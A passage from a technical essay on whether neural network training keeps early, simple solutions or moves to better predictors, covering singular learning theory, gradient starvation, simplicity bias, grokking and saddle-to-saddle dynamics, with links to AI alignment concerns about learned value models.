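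L(w) + ||w||²/(2nσ²),

which is the regularised loss with λ = 1/(nσ²). The Bayesian penalty per example shrinks as data accumulate. If developers keep λ fixed instead, a predictor whose advantage is too small to pay for its larger weights stays too expensive however much data they add.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to AI alignment and raises the opposite worry to Wentworth's. Wentworth feared that a better predictor would displace a good model of human values. In the paper's example, people want the accurate, complicated model, with all its exceptions and moral distinctions, but training may settle on a simpler one that gets most examples right and leaves the exceptions out. More data reduces this risk, whereas it increases the one Wentworth described.

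### Whether gradient descent follows the formula

The formula describes a posterior given n samples, whereas a training run is one network taking many steps. More steps don't generally mean a larger n. The addition network made 40,000 passes over the same 3,800 sums, so n was 3,800 throughout, and the formula by itself doesn't explain why the network would change its method after 10,000 passes. When every batch is new, n does grow with the number of steps, but the network takes only one small step per batch, while the posterior fully accounts for all earlier examples.

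One kind of noisy training has an exact connection to the posterior. If a network moves down the gradient of nL(w) − log φ(w) in very small steps, with Gaussian noise of the right size added at each step, then in the long run it visits weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Researchers use a version of this procedure to estimate c. But a network may not reach this equilibrium in a practical time, and ordinary training doesn't add this noise. Even where the connection holds, longer training brings a network closer to the posterior for its own dataset, not for a larger one.

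*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) compares Bayesian learning with gradient descent in a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network compresses six inputs into two internal dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its solutions look like regular polygons when drawn in those two dimensions. The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon (0.04819 against 0.06874) but a higher learning coefficient (8.5 against 7).

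The free-energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 samples. When Chen and colleagues drew weights from the posterior, they saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the formula works for Bayesian learning at finite sample sizes, at least in this model.

They then trained the network on 1,000 samples with small-batch gradient descent. The loss plateaued at the same polygons that matter in the Bayesian analysis. When the loss dropped, the estimated learning coefficient rose, so training moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, as the posterior does when n grows.

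But Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent switch from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior puts more probability on the hexagon at 1,000 samples. Some runs moved from the pentagon to a variant with the same learning coefficient as the hexagon but a higher loss (0.06180), so the hexagon is better than this variant at every sample size if only loss and complexity count. They say that the switch to the hexagon may be possible but very unlikely at any given step, and that in general two regions may be far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss. The formula includes only the endpoints, so we can't use it to predict whether a network will get from one to the other.

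They therefore proposed only a one-way link, called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever gradient descent moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some sample size. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. The hypothesis doesn't imply the reverse, so training may not reach the better predictor even when the posterior favors it.

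Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a stronger hypothesis, that gradient descent at each step favours the same solutions as the posterior at some sample size, which grows during training. They cite transformers that first approach a generalising solution and later settle on a memorising one with a higher estimated learning coefficient. That order fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't establish how many training steps correspond to a given sample size, so the thresholds of 670,000 and 7.9 million can't be converted into training steps.

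*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models but only "conjecturally related" to the stages of ordinary training. Levine lists this connection as an open problem and points out a difficulty with the definitions. The learning coefficient is defined at a minimum, where the volume of settings that are almost as good shrinks to zero as the standard for "almost as good" gets stricter. At a saddle point some nearby settings are better, so that volume doesn't shrink to zero. If a plateau is a stay near a saddle point, the learning coefficient, which is supposed to explain the plateau, has no agreed definition there. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies how the geometry of the loss affects noisy gradient descent under the conditions of ordinary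 training, with a fixed sample and a small learning rate. It is still unknown whether this approach can explain how networks move among solutions that are close to the minimum but not exactly at it.

Grokking is hard to explain with the idea that training time acts like a growing sample. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses the same free-energy formula to treat grokking as a choice between regions of weight settings. When two solutions have equal training loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower learning coefficient, as *Patterning* (2026) also explains. If the addition rule has the lower coefficient, the posterior should favour it at every sample size, apart from the effect of small terms that the formula leaves out. A growing sample then can't explain why the network memorises first and finds the rule later. The explanation needs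 something outside the formula, such as the assumption by Varma and colleagues that the rule takes longer to learn.

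## The view that early solutions persist

According to the third view, a network may keep an early solution even when a better predictor needs no more resources, because a network that already predicts well makes too few errors to push training towards the better one.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates this with a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book could learn to play chess or to follow the arrows, and either would bring its training loss to zero. Following the arrows is easier, and a network that does so makes no errors in training that learning chess would correct.

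### How an easy feature slows a harder one

A feature is a property of the input that helps to predict the label. Suppose a network gives each example a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two features, and the label y is either 1 or −1. With cross-entropy, the gradient for the second weight is

∂L/∂w₂ = −(1 − p) y x₂, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−ys)).

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, which is about 0.5 at the start. If the first feature raises p to 0.999, the factor 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.001, and the second weight changes 500 times more slowly. The second feature is as informative as before, but the examples that contain it no longer produce much error.

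*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) analyzes a class in which every example has one feature and only some have another. The frequent feature slows the learning of the rare one, an effect the paper named gradient starvation.

In an experiment in *Gradient Starvation*, the feature that a network learned more slowly had almost no effect on its decision boundary. The network had two layers and 500 hidden units, and it had to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. After the points were shifted slightly, a straight line could just fit between the crescents, and the network learned a boundary that depended on horizontal position alone and ran very close to the points. Training for longer, adding weight decay or switching to Adam did not bend the boundary.

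Replacing the penalty on the weights with one on the squared scores did bend the boundary, so the network could represent the better boundary and gradient descent could find it. The original objective was the obstacle, because the network could keep lowering it by using horizontal position alone to raise its scores.

The main theorem in the paper fits the compromise view better. The theorem approximates the network's output as a linear function of its weights, includes weight decay, and shows that strengthening one feature reduces the network's use of another at the minimum. In that approximation the objective has only one minimum, so neglecting the weaker feature is the best trade-off between loss and weight size, and training has no better solution to find.

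### Minima, slow plateaus and stopped runs

An objection to this view is that a solution that has persisted so far may still undergo a transition with more training. Varma and colleagues trained an addition network for 18 million passes, and if they had stopped a little earlier, its early solution would have seemed to persist.

A flat loss curve can have three causes. The network may be at a true minimum, or it may be on a slow plateau, where a downhill direction exists but the gradient is tiny. The third possibility is a stopped run, where the researchers ended the experiment before the network changed, though a reasonable amount of further training would have changed it.

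Starvation by itself produces a slow plateau. In the simplest case the score grows at a rate equal to the remaining error, so that ds/dt = 1 − p, which is close to e^(−s) once s is large. The score then grows like log t, and the remaining error shrinks like 1/t. The total push that a second feature receives between times t₁ and t₂ is

∫ (1/t) dt = log(t₂/t₁).

Training from 1,000 to 10,000 units of time provides a push of 2.3, and a second push of that size takes until 100,000. Doubling or tripling the length of a run is therefore a weak test of whether a starved feature will ever develop.

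When the network in the crescents experiment trains without a penalty, it can't be at a true minimum, because higher scores always lower the cross-entropy a little further. The longer runs make it less likely that training was stopped too early. But the experiment can't distinguish a network that is approaching the curved boundary very slowly from one that will keep raising its scores forever without bending the boundary.

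### Networks that used only the simplest feature

The best-known evidence for persistence comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). The paper used datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly but differed in simplicity. A feature counted as simpler if its best decision boundary needed fewer straight pieces. A "linear" feature needs one piece, because positive examples have high values and negative examples have low ones. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because the two classes alternate across five bands.

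One dataset had one linear feature and 49 of the 5-slab kind. To find out which ones a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which broke its connection to the label. They measured how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the linear feature lowered the score to 0.5. Shuffling all 49 slab features left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the network's confidence.

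The result was the same for several kinds of network, and for a dataset with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. It also held for images that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, where a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Large image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

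Without the linear feature in the 50-feature data, networks of the same kind learned the slab features from the same number of examples and reached 100 per cent accuracy. This rules out a lack of capacity or data as the reason they did not learn the slab features when the linear feature was present. In these datasets, though, the simple feature already predicted every label, so a network had little to gain from learning the others except a decision boundary further from the data.

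A second experiment tests more directly whether networks keep a worse predictor. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so it could predict at most 95 per cent of the labels, while each of the other features still predicted all of them. The networks scored between 94 and 95 per cent on test data and fell to chance when the linear feature was shuffled. Searching over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. Shah and colleagues caution that some version of gradient descent might still do better.

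Accuracy on the training data was higher, between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent. The linear feature can't explain that, so the networks had probably memorised most of the examples that feature got wrong. Memorising them would have removed the errors that could have led the networks to learn a slab feature. In a single pass over fresh data, about one example in twenty would keep producing a large gradient, so the result is good evidence of persistence only on repeated data.

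Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem for a simplified dataset with one linear feature and one 3-slab feature. After a number of steps that doesn't grow with the size of the problem, the weights on the linear feature are large and those on the slab feature have barely moved. The proof uses the hinge loss, which gives an example no gradient once its score passes a threshold. The theorem describes a network early in training, so it can't rule out a later change. The shuffling scores also can't show whether the network is at a minimum or on a slow plateau.

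Later experiments in *Gradient Starvation* confirmed that ordinary training neglects useful features in image recognition, but those features mattered mainly for unusual examples or changed conditions. One network classified the hair of celebrities as blond or dark. Blond men made up 0.85 per cent of the training photographs, and the network was right for 95 per cent of people overall but only about 40 per cent of its worst group. A version of the penalty on scores raised accuracy on the worst group to 83 per cent but lowered overall accuracy to 92 per cent. In another task, a digit's colour agreed with its label 80 to 90 per cent of the time during training, while its shape agreed only 75 per cent of the time because some labels were wrong. Colour was therefore the better single predictor on the training distribution, but relying on it failed badly when the researchers reversed the correlation.

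### A simple solution at the end of training

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved that a simple solution can last until the end of training. They studied wide two-layer networks that start with small weights and learn to predict a number from d inputs. The true relationship is linear, and the labels contain random noise. Once the number of examples exceeds roughly d³ log d, training ends close to the ordinary least squares solution, the linear fit with the smallest squared error. This holds however wide the network is, even if it has enough neurons to fit every training label exactly.

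The cause lies in the first phase of training, when the weights are still small and neurons change direction much faster than they grow. During this phase, the neurons turn towards a few preferred directions. Boursier and Flammarion argue that with enough data there are very few of these directions, so the neurons form a few clusters and a wide network behaves like a narrow one. In their experiments, the clusters mostly remained until the end of training, and a network with so few clusters can't fit the noise.

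Their theorem follows gradient descent with vanishingly small steps through the whole run, so neither a slow plateau nor stopping early can explain why the solution persists. It therefore refutes the claim that continued training always reaches a solution with the lowest training loss whenever the network can represent one. But the solution that persists is nearly the best possible on unseen data, and a network with lower training loss would have memorised noise and predicted worse. So the theorem doesn't describe a network that keeps a simple model when a better predictor of new examples is available.

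### How long the starting weights matter

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much a network's starting weights affect its final accuracy. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, starting from random weights at 25 scales, with ten runs at each. Their measure, initialisation memory, is the difference between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across those scales.

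Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, networks at every scale of starting weights reached more than 99.5 per cent accuracy on the training images. Test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent for the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 barely changed this gap, but other changes to the training procedure nearly removed it.

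| Training recipe, batches of 128 | Gap in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, learning rate 0.001, 300 passes | 26.5 |
| The same, 5,000 passes | about 26 |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Learning rate 0.01, weight decay λ = 0.001 | 17.4 |
| Learning rate 0.01, weight decay λ = 0.005 | below 1 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |

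A network with only two weights shows why long training may not help. Let its output be abx and its loss (abx − y)². Under gradient descent with very small steps,

da/dt = −2(abx − y)bx and db/dt = −2(abx − y)ax.

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b gives them the same right-hand side, so a² − b² never changes. Every pair of weights with abx = y has zero loss, and the starting point determines which pair the network reaches. With weight decay, a² − b² instead shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt).

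Das and colleagues therefore propose measuring the time it takes to forget the starting weights by accumulated regularisation, and not by passes over the data. With learning rate η at each step and batch size b, the three measures are

- (1/b) Σ η² for plain gradient descent, where the effect comes from the noise and finite size of the steps,
- λ Σ η for weight decay,
- Σ η for Adam and similar optimisers.

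When they plotted sensitivity to the starting weights against these quantities, the curves for different batch sizes roughly coincided. They present the formulas as a way to organise their results, because the proofs cover only much simpler networks.

On the first measure, the 300-pass run reached 0.0007 and the 5,000-pass run only 0.012. A run with batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01 reached 4.7, but its gap was still 9.7 points. Reaching 4.7 with the original settings would take about 1.9 million passes. The 5,000-pass experiment makes it unlikely, in practice, that stopping training too early explains the result, but it can't rule out a slow plateau, which the formulas suggest. The comparison could also miss some late changes, because Das and colleagues tested each network when its loss on validation images was lowest.

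A network can keep an early solution without being sensitive to its starting weights. Networks could all learn the same easy solution first and never leave it, and their initialisation memory would be zero. The study is better evidence about solutions that fit the training data equally well. It shows that extra passes over the data alone may not move a network from a poor solution of this kind to a good one. A standard, well-tuned recipe with a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images left no measurable gap and reached 94.2 per cent accuracy, so this kind of persistence depends heavily on the training recipe.

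### Networks that grok and networks that learn steadily

Grokking provides another way to test whether the route through training affects the final network. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that memorised first with networks that improved steadily on training and test data together. The two groups differed only in the scale of their starting weights, since larger weights encourage memorising. If an early solution has a lasting effect, the two groups should end up with different latent models.

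One task was to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Both groups learned the same kind of rule, in which each neuron responds mainly to the sine and cosine of one frequency. A measure of this specialisation, with an expected value of about 0.5, averaged 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the steady ones. The other task, from physics, was to classify a 16-by-16 grid of magnetic spins, each up or down, as ordered or disordered. Both groups learned to compute the energy, which depends on how many neighbouring pairs of spins point in opposite directions.

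The memorising phase had therefore not prevented the networks from reaching the same features. But Manning-Coe and colleagues designed the physics task to favour the energy as a feature, by including grids that a simpler feature would misclassify. Networks that memorise first are more likely to end up with the same features as networks that don't when the task has only one good solution.

The routes did affect how compactly some networks stored their features. In the addition task, more weights could be removed from steadily trained networks with small starting weights before accuracy fell. Among these networks, the more compressible ones had higher training loss, but test loss showed no corresponding pattern. This advantage in compressibility disappeared with larger batches and did not occur in the physics task, so it is only weak evidence of lasting path dependence.

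The two tasks differed during their plateaus, and this difference matters more for the reply about waiting. In the addition task, the features grew sharper while test accuracy was flat, as Nanda and colleagues had found. In the physics task, Manning-Coe and colleagues did not see the energy feature develop before the networks generalised. The weights mostly shrank uniformly. A researcher who examined the features midway through that plateau would have found no sign of the coming change. The absence of a developing rival is therefore poor evidence that an early solution will last.

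*Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton on the same project, reports that the delay before grokking seems to follow a power law in the strength of weight decay, λ, over a range of more than 10,000-fold. Whether a run of a given length shows persistence or a transition can therefore depend on λ.

### Accurate predictors that lack the true law

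Grokking experiments use tasks whose rules researchers know. In more realistic settings, a highly accurate network may have learned the process behind its data or only a set of shortcuts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict planetary orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new systems explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

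To test what else the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on small sets of related problems. A network that used Newton's laws should quickly learn to predict the force on a planet, but this network's force predictions were poor. The researchers then fitted formulas to those predictions for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and didn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

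This is evidence against a single Newtonian latent model, but force is a demanding test. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its orbit hardly depends on its mass if the planet is much lighter than its sun. Representing that mass would therefore do little to improve the predictions of a network that predicts only orbits.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When networks that had learned to predict moves were then trained to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. Getting the remaining squares right would barely improve the next prediction, so prediction error does little to push the network towards representing the full board.

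Neither result shows that an early, easy solution outlasted a better predictor. The orbit network trained for 25 passes through the data, and the tests compare what finished networks learn from new problems. They don't track how the networks' methods changed during training, so they can't rule out that a network was in a minimum or on a slow plateau, or that its training run had simply stopped.

In a reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with an unrelated random representation for each bin. It had to learn which bins were neighbours, and did so only roughly. In a simpler one-dimensional task, more data and fewer bins produced a better map of space. More passes over a small dataset eventually made the map worse,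 because the network began to overfit.

Liu and colleagues then gave transformers the coordinates as continuous numbers and varied how many past positions the models could use. With only two, the force could be read off the internal activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). With 100, the models learned something closer to Kepler's description of orbits than to Newton's explanation. Their activations represented the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9.

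The networks with the longer history also predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two points. So for a network with a long history, Newton's law was not the lower-loss solution in this task. A network that keeps fitting ellipses may have no better predictor to move to, and its failure to discover Newton's law does not show that training got stuck.

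## Saddle-to-saddle dynamics: whether a plateau is a resting place

For some simple networks, a short calculation gives the whole course of training, including how long each plateau lasts and what ends it. This can't be determined from a flat loss curve.

### A linear network with three components

The simplest case is a two-layer linear network, which multiplies the input by one weight matrix and the result by another. The relationship between inputs and outputs in the training data splits into separate components, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. The strength s of each link is the corresponding singular value of the input-output correlation matrix. The rank of a linear map is the number of components it contains.

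Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived formulas for how such networks learn. The error stays nearly flat for long periods, then drops rapidly. The version in *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that the starting weights already line up with the components, and that the two layers start at the same size. Under these assumptions, each component develops independently of the others.

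Two weights, p and q, represent one component, with one weight in each layer. The amount of the component that the network has learned is a = pq, and the component adds ½(s − pq)² to the loss. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

dp/dt = q(s − pq) and dq/dt = p(s − pq).

If p and q start equal, they stay equal. Then a = p², and

da/dt = 2p · dp/dt = 2a(s − a).

While a is tiny, s − a is almost s, so a grows exponentially at rate 2s. Growth stops as a approaches s. The full solution is an S-shaped curve,

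a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st)),

where a₀ is the initial size. Setting a to s/2 shows that the component reaches half its strength at about t = (1/2s) ln(s/a₀).

Suppose the data contain components of strength 3, 1 and 0.1, with a₀ = 0.001 for each. The loss starts at ½(3² + 1² + 0.1²), or about 5.

| Strength of component | Time at half strength | Loss after the network learns it |
|---|---|---|
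| 3 | 1.3 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 0 |

By time 6, the network has removed 99.9 per cent of its original loss, but it takes until about time 34 to learn nine-tenths of the weakest component.

During the long plateau, the network stays near a saddle point. If it had learned the two stronger components exactly and had p = q = 0 for the weakest, every gradient would be zero. Close to that point, the weakest component's share of the loss is roughly ½s² − spq, which falls when p and q grow with the same sign and rises when they grow with opposite signs. A run with a small positive a₀ therefore always leaves the saddle, at a speed that depends on s.

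*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes how, as the starting weights shrink towards zero, the wait near each saddle grows in proportion to the logarithm of one over their initial size, while the move to the next saddle takes a roughly constant time. Very small starting weights therefore produce flat plateaus and comparatively sharp drops. In the example above, the weakest component starts at a hundredth of its final size, so it rises gradually.

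### Why a small gain takes so long

No plateau in this network is permanent, because as long as some component is missing, a downhill direction exists and training eventually follows it. This supports the view that continued training leaves easy solutions behind, but the time it takes depends heavily on how much further the loss can fall.

Learning a component of strength s lowers the loss by ½s², and the component grows at rate 2s. Ignoring the logarithm, the wait is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss reduction, so a component that lowers the loss 100 times less takes about ten times as long to learn. A component of strength 0.001 would lower the loss by only 0.0000005 and, with a₀ at one millionth, would reach half strength at about time 3,450, compared with 2.5 for a component of strength 3. Training ends when the computing budget runs out, and as Rawal and DeWeese (2026)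 point out in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, the final model lacks whatever has not emerged by then.

This delay is not gradient starvation, because the components are independent, so learning the strong ones doesn't change the error on the weak one. The gradient for the weak component is small from the start, but it doesn't fade. If the components overlapped, so that one could partly substitute for another, both the small initial gradient and gradient starvation could slow the network down.

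A small improvement to a network's latent model may act like a weak component. In Wentworth's example, a network that models human values could predict its training labels slightly better by also modelling the raters' mistakes. If those mistakes behaved like a component of strength 0.1, the network would learn the values first and add a correction for the mistakes much later. At least in this simple picture, it would also keep its model of the values. Nobody has shown that concepts in large networks separate this neatly.

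The calculation also applies only to training loss. When examples are limited, some weak components of the training data are sampling noise, and learning them makes predictions on new data worse. Training longer can therefore raise test loss even as training loss falls.

### When weight decay makes the plateau permanent

Adding the penalty (λ/2)(p² + q²) to the loss subtracts λp from the first weight's rate of change and λq from the second's. With p = q, the growth equation becomes

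da/dt = 2a(s − λ − a).

This is the same curve as before with s − λ in place of s. The learned strength ends at max(s − λ, 0). *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) gives the result for whole matrices, where the product of the two weight matrices at a stable equilibrium contains only the components stronger than λ.

With λ = 0.15, the network in the example learns strengths of 2.85 and 0.85 and never learns the weakest component. That component's growth rate is 2(0.1 − 0.15) = −0.1, so it shrinks from the first step. The two-component solution is now a minimum of the regularised loss, so further training does not change it.

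Adding a small amount a of a component lowers the prediction loss by about sa but, since p² + q² = 2a, also raises the penalty by λa. If s is less than λ, even the first small step raises the penalty more than it lowers the prediction loss. The network therefore doesn't learn any component that would lower the prediction loss by less than ½λ² (about 0.011 here) in total. This is the clearest case of the compromise view. Unlike the wait at a saddle, the threshold doesn't depend on how long training lasts.

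Weight decay also slows the learning of components that are only just strong enough to overcome it. Without weight decay, a component of strength 0.2 reaches half strength at about time 13. With λ = 0.15, its final strength is only 0.05, and it reaches half of that at about time 39.

Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, explain that a two-layer linear network with weight decay has only global minima and saddles that training can escape. A plateau in such a network is therefore permanent only if it is the best available compromise between fitting the data and keeping the weights small. Linear networks with more layers have several local minima of different rank, always including the point where every weight is zero, so training can settle at a worse compromise.

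To see how a network can get stuck there, let a component have the same weight p in each of three layers, so that a = p³. Then

dp/dt = p²(s − p³) − λp.

For very small p, the first term is about sp², which is smaller than λp whenever p is below λ/s. Weight decay therefore shrinks a component of any strength to zero if its p starts below this threshold. For example, if s = 1, λ = 0.15 and a₀ = 0.001, then p starts at 0.1, below the threshold of 0.15, and shrinks to zero. Learning the component would have reduced its share of the regularised loss from 0.50 to 0.21. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) gives a general form of this effect, in which weight decay in deeper linear networks shrinks the weakest components most strongly.

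A three-layer network can stay permanently at a solution that is much worse even by the regularised loss, which supports the view that early solutions persist. The outcome depends on the starting weights, since a component that began with p = 0.2 would have grown.

### Narrow solutions inside wide networks

Linear networks are a special case. Zhang and colleagues give a more general account of why training pauses at simple solutions, starting from the observation that any solution of a narrow network also exists inside a wider one.

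Suppose a network with one hidden neuron is too small to fit the data, and has trained until its gradient is zero. A network with two hidden neurons can compute the same function if both neurons have the original input weights and split the original output weight between them. It can also do so if the second neuron's weights are all zero, as long as such a neuron outputs zero. In both cases, the wider network's gradient is zero too. The narrow network's best solution is therefore a fixed point of the wider network, even when the wider network could do much better.

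Such a point could be a local minimum or a saddle. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that it is a saddle in deep linear networks and, under mild conditions, in other architectures. A wide network therefore contains a hierarchy of saddles, and each level corresponds to the solutions of a network with a given number of units.

Training moves through the hierarchy in order because of invariant manifolds, which are sets of weight settings that exact gradient descent never leaves. For example, two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as a single neuron. A neuron whose weights are all zero also stays at zero if it outputs nothing. Conditions like these define manifolds on which the wide network behaves like a narrower one. If a run is close to the manifold with one more effective unit when it leaves a saddle, it follows that manifold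 to the next saddle.

In this theory, complexity is only the number of units, such as kernels or attention heads. This number corresponds to rank in linear networks. In networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, it corresponds to the number of kinks in the function. A lookup table and a general rule could need the same number of units, so the theory doesn't by itself predict which a network will learn first.

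Zhang and colleagues found two causes of the ordering. In linear networks, it comes from the data, because weights grow faster along stronger components. In networks whose units depend on the square of their weights, such as simplified attention, it comes from the random starting weights. A simplified version of the second case is the equation dv/dt = v², with solution v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). If one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.008, then by time 99 the first has reached 1 while the second is still below 0.04, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.25 to 26.

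These causes lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Making all the components of the data equally strong removed the plateaus between components in a linear network but only shortened them in linear attention. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus because it brought the leading heads' starting values closer together. Widening a linear network had little effect. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, they add that dynamics caused by the data lead to low-rank weights, while dynamics caused by the starting weights lead to sparse weights.

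The theory assumes gradient descent with vanishingly small steps on the training loss and no weight decay. Its results about saddles and manifolds cover deep networks, but its analysis of how training moves between them covers only two-layer networks, and is detailed only for units that depend linearly or quadratically on their weights. Training must also start near one of the manifolds, which almost never happens with large random weights. With larger starting weights, the plateaus are shorter and training passes the saddles at a greater distance.

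Even small starting weights don't always lead to saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so a tanh network starts out like a linear one, with rank-one weights. But tanh neurons with proportional weights don't act as a single neuron, and nothing keeps training on a path to the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues think that tanh networks probably don't have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. They also leave open whether they have found every fixed point. If they had, a plateau would suggest that the network was using a solution a narrower network could express.

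### New units and earlier solutions

Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network can go through the entire sequence. They describe this as the first rigorous proof of incremental learning for ReLU networks. The proof covers training inputs that are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), in the limit where the starting weights shrink towards zero.

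In that limit, the network jumps from one saddle to the next, and each jump changes a single neuron. The neuron goes from zero to its final value and fits all the remaining training points it responds to. Town and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that calculates the jumps and their timing without training a network. When they trained a six-neuron network on 64 points, the loss dropped at the predicted times.

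With high probability, the network ends up fitting every training point, so none of the plateaus is permanent. The squared size of its final weights is within a constant factor of the smallest possible for a perfect fit. In Boursier and Flammarion's theorem, a similar network stays at a simple linear fit until the end. The outcomes differ because of the data. The first result is for orthogonal inputs, which can't outnumber the input dimensions, whereas the linear fit persists when the examples greatly outnumber the dimensions and their labels contain noise.

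In these cases the late solution usually extends the early one instead of discarding it. In the linear example, the component of strength 3 stays in place while the network learns the other two. In the ReLU proof, the old neurons don't move. This differs from Hebbar and Hubinger's scenario, in which a late component destroys an earlier one that a safety property depended on. If large networks behaved like these small ones, someone who inspected a network halfway through training could miss what it adds later, but the structure they had found would still be there.

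That does not always hold. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, all the units can move on the way to the next saddle, so earlier units may change. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) mentions that in shallow non-linear networks, an existing group of neurons with matching activity can also split in two. Adding a unit can change the network's behaviour even if every old unit remains, since the output depends on all of them.

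### What remains unproved for deep networks

For deep non-linear networks, most proofs stop after the first escape, when the network leaves the saddle where all its weights are zero. Bantzis and colleagues proved that along the fastest way out of this saddle, the weight matrices in the later layers of a deep ReLU network are close to rank one, and the approximation improves with depth. The first few layers can have higher rank, and the paper gives an example in which the first layer has rank two.

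They therefore suggest a different measure of complexity for these networks, the bottleneck rank, which is the smallest number of intermediate values through which the whole computation can pass. They conjecture that later saddles have increasing bottleneck rank, but their theorems don't cover those saddles.

Rawal and DeWeese worked out how long the first escape takes in deep networks with smooth non-linear units. The answer depends on how many layers start with small weights, not on the total number of layers. Let the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at a normal scale. Apart from constant factors, the escape time is

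- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- (1/Γ) log(1/ε) for r = 2,
- (1/Γ) ε^(−(r−2)) for r of 3 or more,

where Γ measures the direct correlation between inputs and targets. With ε = 0.01 and Γ = 1, these expressions give about 5 for two small layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four. A network with several small layers can therefore spend a whole training run near its first saddle even though a way out exists.

The result requires Γ to be above zero. If no single input direction correlates with the target, this theory doesn't apply, and the relevant research is on leap complexity, which measures how many inputs a network must combine at once. Rawal and DeWeese also found that when the target contains several features and the network outputs a single number, the features leave the first saddle together, in fixed proportions. So a network that stays at a saddle for a long time doesn't necessarily learn one feature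 at a time.

The evidence about later saddles is partial. Kumar and Haupt's *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* proves that a network that starts close enough to a saddle where some neurons' incoming and outgoing weights are all zero stays near it for a long time. Those neurons' weights remain small but turn towards particular directions. The proof covers networks where multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. In experiments, training then moved to another saddle of the same kind. Kumar and Haupt couldn't prove this step, and they describe saddle-to-saddle dynamics over the whole of training as an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

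We don't know whether a plateau late in the training of a large language model is usually a saddle of this kind. Researchers have seen saddle-like plateaus before induction heads form, but the theorems don't cover models of that type, which also train with noise, weight decay and other optimisers.

### An optimiser that learns components in parallel

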